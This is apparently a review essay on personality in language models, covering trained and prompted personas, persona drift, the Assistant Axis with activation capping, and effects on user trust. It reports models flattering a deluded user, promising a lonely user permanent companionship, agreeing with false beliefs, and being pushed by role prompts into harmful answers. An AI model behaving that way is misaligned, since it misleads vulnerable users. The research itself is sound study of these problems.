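In Llama 3.2 3B, prompts changed the model's self-descriptions and training changed its decisions, but Qwen2.5 7B did not show this pattern. The table gives the Feeling rate minus the Thinking rate, in percentage points, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published figures.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B, trained | Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | Qwen2.5 7B, trained | Qwen2.5 7B, prompted |
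|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling answers on the questionnaire | +43.5 | +84.8 | +15.2 | +93.5 |
| Asked for more about a film | +68.9 | −4.2 | +3.4 | +41.2 |
| Called an indirect answer unclear | +69.7 | +2.6 | +3.5 | +14.4 |
| Chose the less-tested machine | −52.9 | −15.2 | −6.9 | −14.2 |
| Chose the riskier gamble | +19.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −4.8 |

On all four decision measures, training separated the two personalities far more than prompting did in Llama, but prompting separated them more in Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume that a trained personality will affect decisions more than a prompted one. In both models, prompting almost completely reversed the questionnaire answers but changed choices much less, so the questionnaire exaggerates the effect of prompting.

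### Giving a trained model the opposite prompt

Liu and colleagues also gave each trained variant the prompt for the opposite preference. Their main example of a trained tendency that persisted despite the opposing prompt is Llama 3.2 3B on the machine task. The table shows how often the model chose the less-tested machine.

| | No prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 78.6% |
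| Feeling variant | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Difference | −43.0 points | −12.3 points |

The Thinking prompt raised the Feeling variant's rate by 35 points, but the rate stayed below the original model's 74.3%. The fairest comparison is with the original model under the same prompt, because this isolates the remaining effect of training. The gap between the two models shrank from 43.0 points to 12.3, so the prompt removed about 70% of the trained effect. The trained tendency remained, but the prompt now influenced the choice more than the training did.

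Liu and colleagues made 138 comparisons of this kind. They call an effect "retained" unless the opposite prompt moves the trained variant to the other side of the original model. By this rule, 102 effects (73.9%) were retained and 36 reversed. The rule is lenient, because an effect that shrinks from 40 points to 1 still counts as retained.

The total of retained effects also includes comparisons in which training had not changed the rate, so there was no effect to retain. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, always chose the faster travel route, whatever its training or prompt, and this adds two to the total. The published figures contain 24 such comparisons. Without them, the share falls to 78 of 114, or 68%, which is still a majority, but many of the remaining effects are small.

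Reversals are hard to interpret too. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier gamble 69.7% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the original model. With the Thinking prompt, the variant's rate fell to 24.4%. The drop probably has little to do with logic overruling feeling, because either prompt made the original model about as cautious. It chose the riskier gamble 22.9% of the time with the Thinking prompt and 23.0% with the Feeling prompt.

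### Tuned and prompted characters in dialogue

Training clearly affected decisions in some of these models, but it doesn't necessarily make a character easier to recognise. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on about 582,000 examples labelled with Myers-Briggs types. Most were posts from online forums, and about 13% came from everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled.

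The models then played pairs of characters in three scenes. Two colleagues discuss who should lead a meeting, two aid workers plan how to distribute medical supplies after a disaster, and two neighbours argue in a supermarket because one isn't wearing a required mask. Each model wrote 225 dialogues. Both the original and the tuned models received the speaker's type in the prompt before every turn, so the experiment compares prompting alone with prompting plus training.

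Three other language models read the dialogues and guessed each speaker's personality type. They were right more often when the original models played the characters than when the tuned models did. For Thinking or Feeling, accuracy was 82.0% for the original Ministral and 73.8% and 72.9% for two tuned versions. For introversion or extraversion, it fell from 59.6% to 46.2% and 44.9%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy also fell for Qwen, but by less.

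The judges often disagreed, particularly about sensing and intuition, where their agreement was close to chance for Qwen. This makes the exact figures doubtful. The training data also matched the scenes poorly. A tuned model could end a conversation with "Love you lots!", which suits a forum better than a workplace. Rajput and colleagues had a similar problem with essays. The result is good evidence that this dataset didn't help, but weak evidence against training in general.

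Liu and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict SPACE, because they counted choices, while Krabbe and Shi measured whether a character was recognisable from its words. A model could easily improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

### Personality or response bias

The trained tendencies in SPACE appear even when the context contains no personality text, so they reflect a lasting change from training, not just consistency with a description the model can see. But a recurring pattern is evidence of a Feeling personality only if "Feeling" describes it well, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

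The labelling of the options may explain part of the effect. In the machine task, the better-tested machine is always B, so a habit of answering "B" could look like a preference for that machine. Results from the gambles, also labelled A and B, suggest such a habit. The Feeling variant chose B more often than the Thinking variant in all four models, by 91.5% to 38.3% in Llama 3.2 3B. Liu and colleagues balanced the order of the options in some smaller experiments, but not in the main machine task. Swapping the labels there would show how much of the effect reflects a preference for the machine itself.

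In tasks where the options are words, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B leaned towards the least committal option, which looks more like hesitancy than empathy. It called indirect answers unclear, asked for more information about films, and chose to hold in 91.5% of stock decisions, compared with 36.3% for the Thinking variant. A habit of choosing B can't explain these choices, because the options weren't letters.

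Other Myers-Briggs traits had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained variants for the other three trait pairs in three of the models. The introverted, intuitive and perceiving variants called answers unclear and asked for more information about films more often than their opposites did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the introverted variant asked for more information in 89.9% of conversations and the extraverted variant in 17.6%. The figures were 95.0% for intuitive and 1.7% for sensing, and 100% for perceiving and 5.0% for judging. Four supposedly separate traits are unlikely to have the same effect by coincidence. Perhaps the training responses for all four share a tentative style that the models learned.

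The results from prompting are also evidence against calling the pattern Feeling. In Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling training raised the rate of asking for more information from 21.0% to 74.8%, but the Feeling prompt lowered it to 5.9%. If both methods had produced the same trait, they should at least have changed this behaviour in the same direction.

Even the hesitancy may partly reflect the format of the answers. Asked whether a speaker believed a statement, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.1 8B answered "uncertain" 96% of the time, usually with an explanation, although the task asked for only a label. On the 75 items where the original and both variants gave only a label, the Feeling variant chose "uncertain" 37 times and the original 36 times. These items may not be typical, so they can't prove that the format caused the difference.

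Liu and colleagues also trained each variant only once. Another training run on the same data might produce effects of a different size.

Researchers can avoid the naming problem by looking at behaviour before choosing the traits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) does this by combining many records of agents at work to find stable tendencies that distinguish one model from another. For the Llama variants, this method might well have produced a trait called hesitancy and none resembling Feeling.

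The name matters because it determines what a developer expects the model to do. Suppose a user writes that a friend is in hospital and asks whether to visit today or finish a report first. A model that puts people first should say to go, while a hesitant one would ask for more details. A test of cases like this, where concern for others calls for a quick decision, would distinguish between the two explanations.

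## Stability over long conversations and across situations

A trait such as hesitancy or warmth is useful to a developer only if it lasts. A model's self-description might stay the same across repeated questionnaires, yet its personality might come across differently when a user mentions a divorce or by the fiftieth turn of a conversation. The same model can therefore appear stable in a study that tests only repetition and unstable in a study of long conversations.

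### Giving the same questionnaire again

Psychologists check a personality test's reliability by giving it to the same people more than once. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) did this with language models and found that their scores varied a lot between measurements and were less stable than people's.

Tosato and colleagues showed that reordering or rewording a questionnaire changes a model's answers. They ran most of their tests at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so chance played little part. Larger models varied less, but part of this difference may only reflect their more extreme scores, since a model that already answers 5 to most questions about kindness has little room to vary. A persona could make models steadier, as playing a Buddhist monk did, or less steady, as playing a person with schizophrenia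 did.

Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and four larger ones less variable. *CAPE*, which tested seven models, found that conversation history made answers more consistent. Model size may explain why the findings differ, but history could also have both effects on the same model. A model that can see its earlier answers tends to imitate them, which makes its answers more consistent within a session. If its first answer happens to be different in the next session, it will imitate that one instead, and the two sessions end up further apart.

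Yu and colleagues measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in what the test measures rather than differences between runs. A value of 1 means every run gave the same profile. They tested ordinary models as well as AutoGen and CAMEL, two agent frameworks (software that adds features such as roles, tools and messages between agents to a model). The table shows the reliability of a single run, first without a situation in the prompt and then with one.

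| System | No situation | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen (using GPT-4o mini) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| CAMEL (using GPT-4o mini) | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Averaging several runs raised every value in the first column above 0.9. The figures are probably a little too high, because Yu and colleagues automatically repeated trials that fell below a reliability threshold.

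Models prompted to play a clearly described person answer consistently across repeated runs. *Stable Personas* had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, 50 times for each version of the prompt. Their self-ratings averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 out of 36, with standard deviations of 1.5, 4.0 and 2.6. Ratings for the moderate persona varied most, perhaps because its description leaves more to interpretation.

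In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced identical scores in all 50 runs. But the models overshot the published scores of the patients they were imitating, so a repeatable profile can still be wrong.

### Changing the situation

Yu and colleagues designed PTCBENCH to test whether a model's personality changes with its circumstances. A model takes a Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. It then retakes the questionnaire after a prompt that puts it in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or has it go through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment.

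Some of the changes were large. After a divorce, GPT-4o mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness. A new relationship or a marriage raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion by up to 9.3 points.

However, the prompt strongly encourages these changes. It tells the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and says that the place and event "might subtly influence your thoughts and reactions". A model that reports more anxiety after a divorce is doing what the prompt suggests. A trivial event, such as buying a kettle, would have been a useful control.

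Yu and colleagues also conclude that life events often affect models at least ten times as strongly as people, but their published figures don't support this. They base the comparison on regression coefficients that don't match the changes in points. For divorce, Claude's scores changed more than GPT-4o mini's, yet Claude's coefficient is only 0.071, close to the human figure of 0.051, while GPT-4o mini's is 1.462. The table for locations also lists the same 30 standard errors for Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B, which two different models would almost never produce. The changes in points may still be right, but the comparison with people is unusable.

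The results for agent frameworks are more informative, because AutoGen and CAMEL both ran on GPT-4o mini. Across the six places, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points in GPT-4o mini itself, by 4 to 6 in CAMEL and by nearly 20 in AutoGen. The framework must account for most of the difference between them. A developer who has tested a model's personality should test it again after building an agent around it.

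Setting a personality in the prompt seems to limit the changes. With a high-extraversion prompt, GPT-4o mini's extraversion fell by 3.3 points after the divorce, compared with 10.3 without a personality prompt. The limits of the scale can't explain the smaller fall, because extraversion started at 52.5 and had plenty of room to drop. They do help explain the neuroticism results. Neuroticism rose by up to 6.2 points after the divorce when the prompt had set it low and fell by 2.7 when the prompt had set it high, but it started at about 14 and 55 out of 60, so in both cases it had far more room to move towards the middle than away from it.

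### Adaptation or inconsistency

People's behaviour also changes with the situation. A sociable person is quieter at a funeral than at a party but still has the same personality. Whole Trait Theory, from personality psychology, treats a trait as the full range of a person's momentary behaviour, with a stable average and variation around it produced by goals, beliefs and moods. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) argues that variation in language models may likewise be flexibility rather than a fault.

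In one study, researchers prompted agents to be high or low on one Big Five trait and had each talk to a neutral agent in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone who was upset. According to a judge model, the high and low agents differed most clearly in small talk and the artwork task. They differed less in the dispute and the conversation with someone upset, which may leave less room for personality.

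This fits the theory, but the agents' vocabulary hardly changed between settings. Highly agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. The agents sounded as cheerful in a refund dispute as in small talk, so they weren't adapting much. The judge was also not blind to the setting, which could have affected its scores.

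A better test would repeat each situation. The table shows invented extraversion scores for two models.

| | Small talk, run 1 | Small talk, run 2 | Dispute, run 1 | Dispute, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Models A and B have the same four scores, and therefore the same average and spread. Model A is reliably quieter in disputes, as Whole Trait Theory would predict. Model B's scores vary just as much, but they depend on the run rather than the situation.

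Repeatable scores alone don't show that a model is adapting to its situation. The change in personality should also persist when the situation is reworded, and it should not appear when only an irrelevant detail changes. An extraverted version of the model should remain more outgoing than an introverted version in the same setting. The change should also make sense, and AutoGen's did not. Its scores were highly repeatable, but its conscientiousness dropped sharply in nearly every place, whereas the human study that Yu and colleagues use for comparison found that people are more conscientious at work.

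### How assigned personas fade

Persona drift is movement away from the intended personality during a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it and offered an early explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round they asked one copy a test question, and a program checked whether the answer still followed that copy's prompt. Within eight rounds, the copy followed its own prompt noticeably less and had begun to follow its partner's.

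Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The weights add up to 1, so new text can reduce the system prompt's share. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped when a new turn began.

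To counteract this, they raised the system prompt's share of attention, π, to a power k between 0 and 1:

new share = πᵏ

With k = 0.5, a 4% share of attention to the system prompt becomes 20%, leaving 80% for the rest of the conversation. The model then followed its prompt for longer, but its MMLU score fell as the intervention got stronger. Repeating the system prompt worked better late in the conversation, though it used up space in the context window. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together, so the causal link remained a hypothesis.

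Newer models also drift from their assigned personas. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas weakened over long dialogues, even when these fit well within the models' context windows. The models' Big Five scores moved towards their scores without a persona, much as Llama's openness returned to its usual level in the 15-turn test comparing a prompt with an adapter.

In *Stable Personas*, observer ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0 out of 36 between the sixth and eighteenth turns. GPT 5.1 had the largest drop, 5.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the smallest, 1.6. Each rating covered the whole conversation so far, so the later turns may have shown even less of the persona. But the persona may also have had less chance to show as the topics changed, especially since the simulated partner asked only bland follow-up questions.

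Researchers have proposed causes besides attention to the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that models have difficulty suppressing competing material as it accumulates, and that sycophancy may add to the problem. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into the pattern its training reinforced most. That would explain why an assigned persona fades into the default assistant, but the default can also shift.

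### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model identified the answers that didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, then subtracted:

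Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean activation across fully played roles

A reply's projection onto the axis measures how far the model's activations extend in that direction. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

You could calculate such a difference for any set of roles, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one was meaningful. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models, this direction closely resembled the Assistant Axis, with evaluators and consultants near one end and figures such as bards and ghosts near the other. Steering along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen played a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". After steering away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer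 with over a decade of experience.

#### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on their own nature or asked them to write in a particular voice. They stayed near the Assistant end when users asked technical questions or requested checklists or edits.

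The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to one can't explain the drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading word, because the shift seems to come from the user's messages rather than build up on its own. In an emotional conversation, successive messages move the model away from its normal range. A practical question can bring it back, as ordinary how-to questions did for Qwen in one case study.

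Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance isn't harmful in itself, since the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role at about the same distance from the Assistant.

#### Long coding sessions

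*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the finding that coding keeps a model in character. The researchers copied real coding sessions at various points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Models tended to say they had no preferences in a new chat, but often chose Python partway through a long session. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like their answers were.

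Something about real working text seems to make models more direct. The change often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Length wasn't the main cause, because the comparison was with meaningless filler text of the same length. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the history of the particular session wasn't essential.

The two studies may both be right, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while models helped with code, and Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is a fault. In chats without tools, the same session text made models break instructions about output format and write longer replies, which is a more practical problem.

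### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to hold models near their default character. Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, even when nothing is wrong. Activation capping changes an activation h only if its projection on the axis v falls below a limit τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the projection, and the limit is its minimum, despite the name "capping". Suppose activations had only two numbers, the axis was (1, 0) and the limit was 2. An activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 3, so it stays the same. An activation of (0.5, 4) has a projection of 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so capping changes it to (2, 4).

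They set the floor at roughly the average for ordinary Assistant replies and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Because the floor is near the average, capping probably makes small changes to many ordinary replies, although Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes it as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave the normal range.

#### Effects on harm and capability

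Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to push a model into a harmful character. Capping lowered the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, or roughly half according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26 to 35%.

Scores held up on four capability tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly. These results are encouraging, but Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best one using the same kinds of test, which tends to make results look better than they are.

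There is less evidence that capping prevents drift in long conversations, and it comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and said their family was worried. Qwen called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Qwen told a lonely user that it would be with them forever, while the capped version suggested contacting other people. A real user would have reacted to the different replies, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with capping.

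Capping also holds a model to one character. It would hinder a developer who wants a theatrical storyteller, because such roles lie at the other end of the axis. This axis may also not be the only one that would work. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar one but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the Assistant.

A fixed axis may also become less accurate as a conversation goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a direction that separates factual from non-factual statements at the start can classify the same information the opposite way by the end. Steering along one direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Nobody has yet shown whether the Assistant Axis keeps its meaning after hundreds of turns. Its value for current products is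 unknown too, because Lu and colleagues tested no leading commercial models and turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

Capping requires access to a model's activations, which most developers don't have. Ding and colleagues tested a method anyone can use, inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the kind of answer they wanted. This restored the usual manner of nearly all the models they measured. Results with control messages suggested that the interruption itself caused part of the effect, so the exact wording of a reminder may matter less than having one.

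## Personality and users' stated trust

If an assistant keeps its personality through a long conversation, the user has time to form an opinion of it. Part of that opinion is trust, a stated belief that the assistant is competent or well-meaning. People can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A traveller might think that a booking assistant gives accurate flight information but steers customers towards expensive flights, or that it is well-meaning but gets departure times wrong.

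### Warmth and competence

Psychologists make a similar distinction. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and three colleagues published in 2002, people judge others by warmth (what they intend) and competence (whether they can do it). People tend to see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. They may like someone who seems warm but incompetent, yet they are less likely to defer to that person.

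*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites survey research in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than perceived competence did. But a survey can't show whether warmth leads to trust, since people may describe an AI as warm because they already trust it. To find out whether a warmer personality increases trust, researchers have to randomly assign users to AIs with different personalities.

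They also need a good measure of trust, and the names of trust scales can be misleading. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) asked users whether they were confident in a chatbot, found it reliable and could trust it. They group this scale with warmth, although reliability is closer to competence. Yazan and colleagues have a "competent trust" scale, but its items cover bias, honesty and integrity, which mostly concern intent. Their "emotional trust" scale covers whether users feel secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant.

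### Similar personalities and similar opinions

Eder and colleagues measured the extraversion and opinions of 1,000 people in the UK, then had them discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The five topics included space exploration and higher taxes for the rich. A system prompt made the assistant either extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against the proposal. The "critical" assistant criticized the proposal rather than the user, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others.

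They had three hypotheses about which assistants would get higher ratings for trust, competence, warmth, persuasiveness and satisfaction, and would also change more opinions:

- extraverted assistants, compared with introverted ones
- assistants whose personality matched the participant's
- assistants that shared the participant's opinion

The first hypothesis clearly held only for warmth, which averaged 3.42 out of 5 for the extraverted assistant and 3.03 for the introverted one. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because one of the four warmth items is "The chatbot is sociable," and sociability is part of extraversion. The two assistants were rated almost the same on trust (3.42 and 3.37) and competence (3.90 and 3.82).

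The result for satisfaction is unclear. The extraverted assistant scored 3.60 and the introverted one 3.37. Eder and colleagues call this difference non-significant in their text (p = 0.064) but mark it as highly significant in their regression table. The table is probably right, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large with about 500 people per group and ratings that typically vary by about a point. If so, people were more satisfied with the extraverted assistant but didn't trust it more.

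The results did not support the second hypothesis. Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted assistant about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extraverts did. The third hypothesis held for all five ratings. The table shows the trust that Eder and colleagues' regressions predict for people one point from neutral, on scales from −2 to 2.

| Participant | Assistant like the participant | Assistant unlike the participant |
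|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
| In favour of the proposal | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Against the proposal | 3.67 | 3.08 |

Trust was about half a point higher with a shared opinion and 0.17 to 0.30 points lower with a shared personality. Opinion explained only 4.9% of the variation in trust between people, and personality only 0.9%.

Older research suggested that people prefer computers with personalities like their own. Eder and colleagues offer two explanations for the opposite result, neither of which they tested. Introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going with an assistant that is also reserved, or people may have got used to outgoing chatbots. The prompt also changed traits other than extraversion. On a questionnaire, the extraverted version of GPT-5 scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open than the introverted version, and less neurotic,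 so any of these traits could have affected the ratings.

#### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Participants rated an assistant as more persuasive if it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. According to the regression estimates, someone moderately opposed to a proposal moved 0.38 points towards supporting it after talking to an assistant that argued for it, and 0.11 points further against it after talking to one that argued against it. The assistant's personality made no difference to the persuasiveness ratings or to opinion change. Opinions changed by an average of 0.198 points with the extraverted assistant and 0.200 with the introverted one.

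The side the assistant argued clearly mattered, since people who started with the same opinion ended about 0.4 points apart depending on it. But the experiment does not establish that disagreement persuades better than agreement. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them, and here that would look like persuasion by the opposing assistant. No group answered twice without a conversation, so the results can't separate this effect from persuasion.

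### Greetings, emojis and personal examples

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth more directly, on a subject nobody already had an opinion about. Their 407 participants, also from the UK, read about Harborview, an invented city that plans to build flood barriers. Experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

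The assistant had the same prepared arguments in all four conditions. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The personalized version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. A third version did both, and a plain one did neither. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, and how far confidence in the experts fell.

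| Assistant | Perceived warmth | Emotional trust | "Competent" trust | Fall in confidence in experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.24 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 points |
| Personalized | 4.73 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 points |
| Warm | 5.37 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 points |
| Warm and personalized | 5.46 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 points |

Participants noticed the warmth, but it didn't make them trust the assistant more on either scale. The estimated effect on emotional trust was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a gain of half a point is unlikely.

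The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for differences between participants, adding warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, and adding personalization alone by 7.6. The assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one (the 3.6-point difference was not significant), though it would have barely lowered confidence if the two effects had added up. The interaction between warmth and personalization is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 21 points.

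Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise or personal references may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that personal references may seem odd in a neutral tone but natural in a warm one. They didn't ask participants about either explanation. The personalized answers were also about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. But length can't explain why personalization hurt only the neutral assistant.

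None of this detectably affected the final decision. Of the participants who had approved the budget, 54 to 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to. There was no correct answer, so these switches were not necessarily mistakes.

Trust did predict how far people moved away from the experts, but puzzlingly, people with more "competent" trust moved further and people with more emotional trust moved less. Yazan and colleagues relate this to the stereotype content model, in which people don't defer to someone who is warm but incompetent. The result only weakly supports that explanation, because the "competent" items are about honesty. The two scales also correlate at about 0.77, which makes it hard to estimate their effects separately.

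In both experiments, a change that made the assistant seem warmer did not make users trust it more. One possible reason is that current models are already friendly; participants rated even the neutral assistants slightly above the midpoint for warmth. Another is that greetings and emojis convey only shallow warmth. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm also offered empathy and validation, and they agreed with false beliefs more often than the original models did. If users trust assistants that share their opinions, such a model could gain trust by agreeing with them, even if its tone had no effect.

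### Telling users about an AI's motives

A company can also describe its assistant's personality to users without changing the assistant. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 participants that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The participants then talked to it for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. About half used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

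| Chatbot and statement | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: "trustworthy" | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: "empathetic" | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: "effective in giving mental health advice" | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: "trustworthy" | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

One sentence about the motives of the same GPT-3 chatbot changed users' trust by as much as 1.3 points. The description had no effect on trust in ELIZA, apparently because a favorable introduction can't make up for a bad conversation. ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense.

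The two kinds of trust also differed somewhat in the GPT-3 ratings. People who were told that the chatbot was manipulative rated it 0.78 points less trustworthy than people who were told it had no motives, but they rated its advice almost equally effective. They seem to have doubted its intentions but not its ability. Describing the chatbot as caring raised both ratings, so people who believe a chatbot means well may also be more likely to believe it is competent.

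According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring agreed after using it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped GPT-3 users by what they came to believe, the gap in trust was much larger than when they were grouped by what they had been told. Trust was 5.17 among those who believed the chatbot was caring and 2.38 among those who believed it was manipulative. This comparison is less reliable, because a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

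MIT News also describes a feedback loop, in which users who think a chatbot is caring write more positively, and the chatbot responds in kind. The evidence is better for a negative loop. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative over time. Among those who thought it was caring, the users' messages showed no significant trend, and the chatbot's became only very slightly more positive. The contrast with ELIZA suggests that descriptions matter more when the chatbot is better, and current models are far better than GPT-3, but two chatbots are too few to establish a trend.

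### Servants, partners and competitors

Companies often describe an AI product by its relationship to the buyer. Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen tested three such roles in a *Psychology & Marketing* study, described in *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, 634 people saw a fitness robot presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor in a simulated online shop. The competitor made people feel most threatened and least dominant, and they were least willing to buy it. The servant did best, with the partner close behind.

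Lee and Shen asked about threat, dominance and willingness to buy, not trust, so their study is only indirect evidence about trust. The result fits the stereotype content model, in which people see competitors as cold. But a buyer could prefer a servant robot without believing that it gives better fitness advice.

Two further experiments tested how the role interacts with shape and humour. A competitor robot seemed less threatening with rounded shapes than with sharp angles, but shape made little difference for a servant. Sarcastic humour made a servant much less appealing, whereas people took the same humour from a partner as banter. A developer who advertises an obedient assistant and then gives it a cheeky personality may therefore get a worse reaction than either choice would get alone. The preference for servants also isn't universal, since highly motivated people sought out products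 that challenged them.

*Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) found that presenting an AI as a partner rather than a servant had undesirable effects when a service failed. Drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn reduced these effects.

### Matching the AI's personality to the user's

Matching an assistant's personality to the user's might improve the work they do together, as well as the user's ratings of the assistant. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested this with 1,258 people in the United States, each of whom spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Its prompt set each of the Big Five traits to high or low, chosen at random. The pairs made 7,266 advertisements, and another 1,168 people rated the text, the images and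 how likely they were to click.

The table lists the pairings with significant effects. Any number shown is the effect on the three ratings combined, in standard deviations (SD).

| Person high in | AI high in | Effect on the advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | worse on all three ratings (−0.39 SD) |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | worse text (−0.29 SD) |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | fewer likely clicks (−0.26 SD) |
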